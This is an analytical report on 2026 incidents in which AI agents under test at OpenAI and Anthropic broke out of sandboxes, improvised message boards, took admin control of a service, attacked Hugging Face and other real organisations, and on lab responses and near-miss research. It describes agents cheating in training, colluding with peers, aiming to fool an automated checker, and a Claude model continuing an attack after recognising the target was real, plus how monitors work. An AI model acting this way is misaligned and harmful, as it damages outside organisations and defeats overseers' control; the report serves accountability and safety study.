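When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In some RL runs, models had earned high scores for cheating or probing systems outside their task, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the research model to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to channels the agents improvised.

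Peer influence seems to have been strong. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% joined in. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also showed an inclination to help their "peers". Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to give the others information. A lab that tests agents one at a time could easily miss this.

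### The limits of the outside review

METR and Redwood published a joint report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts instead of about 285. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, which makes their account of the attack's scale fairly reliable.

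The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The joint report therefore can't confirm what OpenAI has told the public about its missed warnings.

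OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admitted that their worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction.

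A less obvious weakness is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. The finding about motive depends more on Sol's reliability than the message count does, because the investigators relied on Sol to select and summarize the agents' reasoning.

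METR itself has called for wider investigations, according to The Decoder, in which outside researchers would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a lab's planned fixes address them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

### The signs before the attack

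The first signs came two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent in training received a task that was unintentionally impossible, because it needed files from the internet and the agent could not reach the internet. The agent tried and failed to break through an internal service to get them. Within days other agents were using the same service to leave each other messages, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through it. OpenAI's report says that an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but it describes no response.

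On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, the scanning could have looked like expected behaviour. The staff also may not have known that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before.

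The agents stayed so active that the service crashed late on 4 July. The next day staff found evidence of an administrator-level takeover. They shut the service down, rebuilt it without the flaws they had found, and reported the vulnerability to its developer, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

The decision to resume looks like a worse mistake than the decision on 27 June. By 7 July OpenAI had received two alerts in nine days and knew that agents under test had taken over one of its systems. It treated this as a software fault and repaired it, but this did not address the agents' tendency to look for other faults. Staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate it or what it meant. The information either had not reached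 them or had not been presented in a way that made its importance clear.

OpenAI had also had a warning from other work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that tests before deployment had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests, added monitoring that follows a model's actions over a whole task, and then restored some access. OpenAI concluded that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and it later reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. It published the paper on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to that attack. Until then, its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on staff's use of models for coding than on research tests such as ExploitGym.

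The intrusion into the Australian health services portal on 18 June came before the attack, but OpenAI did not find it until 11 August, so nobody there could have acted on it in July. The delay is evidence of poor monitoring, which is a separate problem from the poor judgement evident in OpenAI's response to the alerts its monitoring raised on 27 June and 5 July.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and an alert would not have been enough, because OpenAI already had one two weeks before the break-in.

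### What California alleges and what OpenAI admits

OpenAI admits in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It calls the attack entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit.

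OpenAI's own timeline largely supports the claim that warning signs were missed. It is harder to establish that they were ignored, because that implies somebody understood the danger and carried on anyway. Staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, but the public evidence doesn't show how much they understood. Internal messages from that week would help settle this, but the state complains that OpenAI has given it little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

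The two accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company found out from its own alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face supplied evidence the next day that the two cases were connected. In both accounts, OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had gone public.

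According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. This is the state's description of what OpenAI told it. The opening pages of the complaint do not define a loss of control, so the cases could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to something close to the July attack. Without knowing what happened in each case, we can't tell from the number how dangerous OpenAI's testing was.

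One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. OpenAI described it as an outlier caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may have been rare, but if OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times, it lost control of them often.

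### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500, so a spot check of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

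All three incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps to run cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live. Claude went looking for its fictional targets and found real ones:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name that Irregular had chosen for a fictional one. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the system was real, and it kept going.
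- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

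Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told something false. That is a reasonable reading of most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after it had worked out the truth. Anthropic noted that its newest model behaved best, but was rightly cautious about the comparison, which involved only three models, each in a different test.

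Irregular's share of the blame is unclear. Anthropic gave its own account and said that Irregular was conducting a separate investigation. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the connection beforehand or reading the logs, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The case still shows a weakness of outsourced testing, which is that each company can assume the other has checked the barrier.

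The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cybersecurity tests. Wijk and colleagues cite its report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. If so, the problem is harder to blame on one badly configured test at one lab.

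OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic named it as the reason, started within two days and looked for the failure OpenAI had described. It also praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other labs to do similar reviews. The search uncovered intrusions at three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion, so they might never have learned of it without OpenAI's disclosure.

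### How long disclosure took

The table counts each lag from the date of the event, or from its first day if it lasted longer.

| Event | Date | Who detected it | Disclosure | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July to the organisations it could reach, 30 July to the public | At least 88 days for the earliest case |
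| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health services portal | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | 10 September to the Australian government | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; by OpenAI, 20 July to Hugging Face and 21 July to the public | 5 days for Hugging Face, 9–10 days for OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside service | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring system, after about 15 minutes | Late September | 10 days at most |

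Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to disclose. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Notification was slow only in the Australian case, where OpenAI took 54 days to find the intrusion and then another 30 to tell the government. A legal deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident could have shortened only those 30 days. To shorten the delay before discovery, labs would have to search their records more often.

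The attack on Hugging Face was also discovered quickly because the company was unusually well prepared. It runs its own AI systems and had software monitoring for intrusions. A small business with a weak password is much less likely to notice an agent in its systems, so the people harmed depend on the lab to find the intrusion and tell them.

### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's monitoring was much faster by September. It took about 15 minutes to catch the agent that reached an outside service on 20 September, whereas agents had misused OpenAI's internal service for weeks in May and June.

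A reviewer started work almost at once, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. OpenAI's new rules allowed only 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm. On 27 June, the agents had also kept running while people looked into an alert. OpenAI had largely fixed the delay in noticing, but it still took too long to stop a run that someone was already examining.

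## What did the labs change after the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice, in August and September, and began to monitor its most capable models much more closely. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests in July. By the end of November it had also delayed its next model, held back some releases and begun moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work. Meta and Google announced much less. Most of the changes were temporary, and outsiders can check few of them.

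### OpenAI's pause in August

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some work on frontier models that could run code or reach the internet. It then introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, as Maundrill reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026). The security testing may matter most, because OpenAI had already tried to keep the July agents off the internet and had resumed its tests on 7 July believing it had repaired the barrier.

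Several stoppages overlapped that month, and press reports often ran them together:

- On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, its unreleased model, until that work met stricter security controls. Astra work was still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems.
- OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models it intended to release.
- It also put its largest planned RL run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

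On 3 September, 27 days after pausing work on Astra, OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI had by then concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it limited the model's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. The August pause therefore changed how OpenAI worked on Astra and which version most customers received, but it delayed the model by weeks at most.

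### OpenAI's pause in September

The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered the use of these models with tools, and linked the pause to the agent that got past its network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

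OpenAI said it would end this pause when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported, and it set no date. A condition is better than a date if the repairs turn out to be harder than expected, because a fixed date creates pressure to restart on time. But only OpenAI can judge whether this condition is met. A published safety case would let outsiders examine the argument for restarting and, if they disagreed, point to the step that failed.

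### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' summary of the report.

This is a stronger sign of change than either pause. A pause delays work that a lab still plans to finish, but here OpenAI decided not to sell a nearly finished product because of how it behaved. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, that behaviour problems could block a launch. It was an easier case than that update, though, because OpenAI now had test results and not only testers' doubts. GPT-6 Astra was also less than four weeks old, so OpenAI could drop the update and still have a new flagship to sell.

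### How OpenAI's new monitoring works

OpenAI's monitoring system uses classifiers to flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, reasoning and actions. Maundrill reports that OpenAI designed the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the first detection.

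An obvious weakness of the automated investigators is that models may try to fool them, as the July agents aimed to do with an automated checker. In response, OpenAI is working on the models as well as the monitors, with extra controls during RL training to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. These controls could make a model misbehave less or hide its misbehaviour better, and it would be hard to tell which from a fall in the number of alerts.

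The monitoring was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI published another account of its safeguards. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August, as Heath reported, but a lab can reverse that kind of shift without announcing it.

### Anthropic's first response

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when it found signs that Claude had reached the internet during some of them. It also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An RL environment is a simulated setting where a model attempts training tasks, such as repairing files or exploring a network.

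In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less serious, had happened at the company. He blamed them partly on its failure to filter out all broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A broken environment can teach a model bad habits because cheating may be the only way to score well in it. OpenAI had found something similar when it reviewed its training records.

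Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running the finished models), according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Unlike hiring new safety staff, moving people from these teams slows capabilities work as well as adding to safety work, because these teams build and run the models.

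### The delay announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented further steps as a voluntary start on the rules he wants governments to adopt. The most prominent was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training Anthropic's next frontier model. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

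Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). It makes sense to do this work before pre-training, because once training begins there are weights to steal and it's hard to remove what the model learns from badly chosen data. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

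Mathur describes what the company was doing with the time:

- It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
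- It was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude.
- It was improving its RL environments and pre-training data.
- It had begun to assess whether major new algorithms were safe, and whether it could still monitor models trained with them, before using them in training.

Outsiders can't tell from the figure of 18,000 alone how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. Amodei said that AI tools were finding flaws on this scale across the industry. If so, the number reflects how good the tools have become more than whether Anthropic's security was unusually poor or is now unusually good.

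The check on new algorithms could matter more in the long run. A new training method can make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, and a lab in a hurry will usually notice the added capability first. If Anthropic ever rejects an effective method because it makes models harder to monitor, that would be good evidence that the check affects the lab's decisions. Outsiders may never hear about it, though, since labs keep their algorithms secret.

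### Did Anthropic pause releases too?

Press accounts agree that Anthropic was holding back releases, but differ on how many. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. A critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, says Anthropic is holding some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve.

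The narrower description fits Anthropic's behaviour better. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the hold either began after that or did not cover them. A lab can also hold back "general release", meaning release to all customers, while giving selected organisations access.

The hold on releases is separate from the training delay. It applies to models that Anthropic has already trained and depends on better detection of misuse, while the delay applies to a model that does not exist yet. Landymore's statement that Anthropic was holding off releasing its next model does not describe the delay, though it is easy to read that way. A model that starts pre-training in January would not have been ready for sale in November under either schedule.

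### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said it would experiment with a waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and the company may lengthen the wait later.

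The wait is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei said that AI could not yet do this without human involvement but might soon. He compared a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait slows the loop and gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

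The current two-week wait is mild because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research. It loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one, though that may be considerable, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. But Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. His own company apparently considers that too big a sacrifice to make alone, or wants to try a shorter wait first.

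Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work, and that the essay includes no provision for anyone to check the 14 days or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. The boundary is blurry, since a researcher who uses a new model to build better RL environments may be improving both alignment and capability. A log would not settle such cases, but it would show outsiders how often Anthropic relied on the exemption.

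The wait is still the most unusual of the changes, because it will apply again to each new model. If Anthropic keeps to it, the wait will also slow research more as Claude does more of the work.

### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He gave the delay as an example while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The example therefore supports letting each lab decide case by case when to hold a model back, which is a different policy from Amodei's.

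Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today. Freedom Bunker, which is openly sarcastic about the calls to slow down, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Google said this last model ranked first on an index of coding agents. A restricted launch can be a serious precaution if the lab uses the time to find problems, but labs also launch in stages when they are short of computing power or want early customers to find ordinary bugs.

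### Which changes can outsiders check?

The table sorts the main changes by how long they are likely to last. A pause ends when the lab decides to resume, reassigned resources stay in place until the lab moves them again, and a standing rule also applies to future models.

| Lab and change | Date in 2026 | Type | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses RL training and holds its largest run | August | Temporary pause | None published |
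| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Temporary pause | None published |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Temporary pause, with no end date | Release is visible, test results are not |
| OpenAI shifts resources towards safety | August | Moved resources | None published |
| OpenAI monitors all internal use of models with tools | August to November | Standing rule | None published |
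| Anthropic halts cybersecurity tests and riskier RL environments | July and August | Temporary pause | None published |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | November to January | Temporary pause | None published, but also stated in a legal filing |
| Anthropic holds back some general releases | November | Temporary pause | Releases are visible, unreleased models are not |
| Anthropic moves dozens of staff, then over 100 more | By November | Moved resources | None published |
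| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in capability research | Announced in November | Standing rule, on trial | None published |
| Meta delays a Muse model | By September | Temporary pause | Release is visible, reasons are not |
| Google restricts first access to Gemini 4 Argon | September | Temporary pause | Access is visible, reasons are not |

Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but the public must rely almost entirely on what the labs say about training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts.

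Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is the best evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

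Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to a lab's staff and systems, could check much of the rest. But the commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs promised these evaluators employee-like access and have so far given them less, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property.

### Which changes did the incidents cause?

Of the labs' changes, Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity tests has the clearest cause. Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it found its own incidents and gave them as the reason, and there is no sign that it had already planned to stop. It was looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, so the July attack at least made the halt happen sooner.

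OpenAI's new controls on work that runs code or reaches the internet are nearly as clear a case. They address what went wrong in July, and OpenAI said the attack had made its work on safeguards more urgent. That wording suggests that some of the work was already under way. If so, the attack affected when the work was done more than whether it was done.

The August pause of Astra is a weaker case, because a rule OpenAI already had could explain it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical capability threshold, regardless of release plans. OpenAI found in August that Astra might have reached one, so it had reason to tighten its controls on the model even without the attack on Hugging Face. The attack may have made OpenAI apply the rule earlier or more strictly, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

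The September pause is easier to credit to incidents. The Astra threshold no longer explains it, because OpenAI had settled the threshold question at the start of the month and had already begun releasing the model. The press disagreed about which incident prompted the pause, but each candidate involved OpenAI's agents accessing something they should not have. Earlier incidents probably contributed too. Without those in July, OpenAI might have stopped only the affected run.

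GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI shelved it over results from its own tests. An incident can still influence such a decision by making a lab take a bad result more seriously. A model that strays outside its authorised scope probably looked more dangerous in September than it would have in May, but that is a guess about what OpenAI's leaders were thinking.

Comparing labs is of limited help because few of them were free of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Meta disclosed its own AI exploit incident in early August. Google is the closest to a comparison lab, and its run of releases in October and November suggests that labs without a well-known intrusion felt less need to slow down. But Google also had a commercial reason to hurry, since OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the lead.

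Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). According to Tech Trenches, the delay ran from February to June, before anyone knew about the July attack or Claude's intrusions. Anthropic therefore accepted a longer delay without an incident than the one it announced in November. This suggests that a lab doesn't need an incident to hold back a model, at least if it already worries about what its models can do.

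### Amodei's denial

Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the November delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. He said Anthropic was acting proactively to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay should not count as a response to an incident under the second of the four tests, which considers the lab's stated reason.

In September Amodei said he wanted the industry to slow down because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He warned that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By late October Anthropic had decided to delay its next model.

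Both statements can be true. The denial rules out a particular event in the autumn that made Anthropic stop, but the July attack could still have changed Amodei's view of how much safety work a new model needs, and his September essay is good evidence that it had. Anthropic also used the delay partly to improve its training environments, after Amodei had blamed broken ones for earlier incidents at the company.

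Other parts fit the incidents less well. The only purpose given in the filing for the delay was to protect the weights from theft, and nobody stole a model's weights in July. Anthropic had worried about such theft since at least May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections. Most likely, the incidents made Anthropic's leaders more willing to accept a delay, and much of the work they used it for was already planned.

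Anthropic also had reasons to word the denial as it did. It had listed its shares 11 days earlier and would not want investors to suspect a hidden breach, and "proactive" sounds better than "late". The denial could still be true, but it was written partly to reassure, so it is safest to read it as covering only what it mentions.

### What the changes cost

OpenAI's monitoring needs extra computing power, and the company said that the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI added that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, credits commercial competition with driving progress and giving people choice.

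Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delays also hurt its competitive position. He called six weeks substantial because the leading US labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could halve that lead. In October he wrote that holding back Mythos had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

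The delay to pre-training looks smaller beside the speed at which Anthropic is now developing its models. METR, which spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a year in which all progress stopped for six weeks would still bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. A delay in pre-training stops much less than that, because work on existing models continues. The delay gives safety staff more time before one model, but it does not slow Anthropic to its 2025 pace.

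Moving staff may set back Anthropic's capability research more than the delay does. More than 100 experienced engineers are hard to replace, and a team that loses its senior technical leaders can slow down out of proportion to the number of people who left. Anthropic can partly make up for this with Claude, which does a growing share of the company's research and programming. As Claude gets better at that work, moving people away from capability research will slow it less.

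### Do the changes also serve the labs commercially?

Critics have suggested that the labs' caution is advertising. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's September essay ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that pacing was nowhere near enough. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market at the time, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

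The newsletter Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case, comparing the timing of Anthropic's warnings with that of its products and financing. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing, and the November essay came out 11 days after the listing. The delay affected a training run that nobody outside Anthropic can see, while the products that bring in revenue came out on time. Anthropic described the delay to investors as a business risk in October, then presented it to the public as leadership on safety.

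The two descriptions of the delay are compatible, since a safety measure can be responsible and also bad for business. The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events in the autumn of 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to one. The newsletter concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The point about products is stronger. Customers could buy new versions of Anthropic's best models in November, so the delay had not yet cost the company much revenue. Any loss would come in 2027, if the next model reaches the market later than a rival's.

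Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. The rise suggests that investors expected the delay to do little harm, but it is poor evidence that they reward caution, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global indexes.

Amodei has been open about the commercial side of his "race to the top", which assumes that good safety practices attract staff, and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy the practices to keep up. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to let the companies they turned down know. The weakness of this approach is that it rewards practices that outsiders can see and admire, while much of the important work after the July attack, such as reading old logs and repairing training environments, is neither visible nor impressive.

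Self-interest explains some of the changes better than others. Anthropic has good business reasons to protect its weights and algorithms, because a thief could sell them to a competitor or use them to build a rival product. It would probably have tightened that security eventually even if no agent had escaped. It is harder to see what Anthropic gains, beyond some good publicity, by keeping its newest model out of capability research for two weeks when its competitors can use theirs immediately.

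## Why do near-misses often fail to change behaviour?

Labs made most of their 2026 changes after agents had got into real systems, although OpenAI had seen milder signs of trouble weeks earlier and carried on testing. People in other industries have made similar mistakes. Researchers who study near-misses find that people tend to count an event as a success if it turns out well, even when only luck prevented a disaster. A near-miss can therefore leave an organisation less careful than if nothing had happened.

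### How people judge a lucky outcome

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. In different versions of the story, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near-miss. People rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and clearly higher than after a failure.

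These ratings are hard to defend, because only luck separated the near-miss from the failure. A manager who gets full credit for a near-miss also has little reason to investigate it, and Dillon and Tinsley argue that both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn.

In a second set of experiments, students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses, and that group made riskier choices. They distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and suggest that news of a near-miss made the danger feel smaller even though the statistics gave no reason for it to.

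The same thing happens with natural disasters. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people mistook good luck in earlier storms for a sign that they could withstand the next one. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who heard about a near-miss without bad consequences took fewer precautions than people who heard nothing. They were as willing to take risks as everyone else, but they were more optimistic, and this optimism explained the weaker precautions. Telling such people to take fewer risks may therefore do little good, because they don't think they are taking any.

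These experiments used invented situations, and someone rating a fictional manager has less at stake than someone deciding whether to stop a real project. But the NASA participants made the same mistake as the students, so working in a risky field was not enough to prevent it.

### "It held" or "it almost failed"

Near-misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People took more precautions when they saw the near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, but underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes at home, cruises in hurricane season and oil drilling in the path of a storm.

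The researchers call the first kind of event a "resilient" near-miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. The same event often fits both descriptions. If an agent escapes its sandbox but finds nothing worth attacking, one engineer may report that no outside system was harmed and another that the sandbox failed.

Tinsley and colleagues defined a near-miss narrowly, as a good outcome that depended on chance. They left out disasters that people prevented by a heroic last-minute effort. The role of chance matters when a lab reviews an event, because the lab is sometimes right to conclude that its safeguards worked. If an agent tries to reach the internet and the sandbox stops it as designed, the lab has learned something reassuring about the sandbox and something worrying about the agent. The lab gets no such reassurance about its defences if the attempt fails only because an outside server happened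 to be down. Both events would look the same in a log that records only harm.

Some people are also more inclined than others to see a near-miss as a warning. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question test of this tendency, which its developers tried on 298 people recruited online. The scores helped predict how people would respond to a near-miss in a disaster scenario. If the same is true in labs, the response to an alert depends partly on who is on call. Most decisions to stop a training run or a test involve more than one person, but less is known about what groups do when their members disagree about a near-miss.

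### What rocket launchers learned from failures

Organisations seem to respond much more strongly to outright failure. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch satellites, rockets and shuttles, where failures are very public and hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). They found that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failure faded more slowly. They also found that how much an organisation learned depended on the size of the failure and on its prior experience.

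In October 2002, for example, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. Atlantis returned safely and NASA kept flying. Three months later foam hit the wing of Columbia, which broke apart on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. NASA then grounded the shuttles for more than two years.

The statistics behind the launch study are less reliable than the example. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists it among several studies that used a faulty method, which compares the result of each attempt with the running totals of past successes and failures. If you group the attempts by how many failures came before them, each group except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure. The failure always comes when the group's total of successes is highest, so accumulated success appears to cause failure. The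 next group starts with one more failure in the total and a new run of successes, so failure appears to improve performance.

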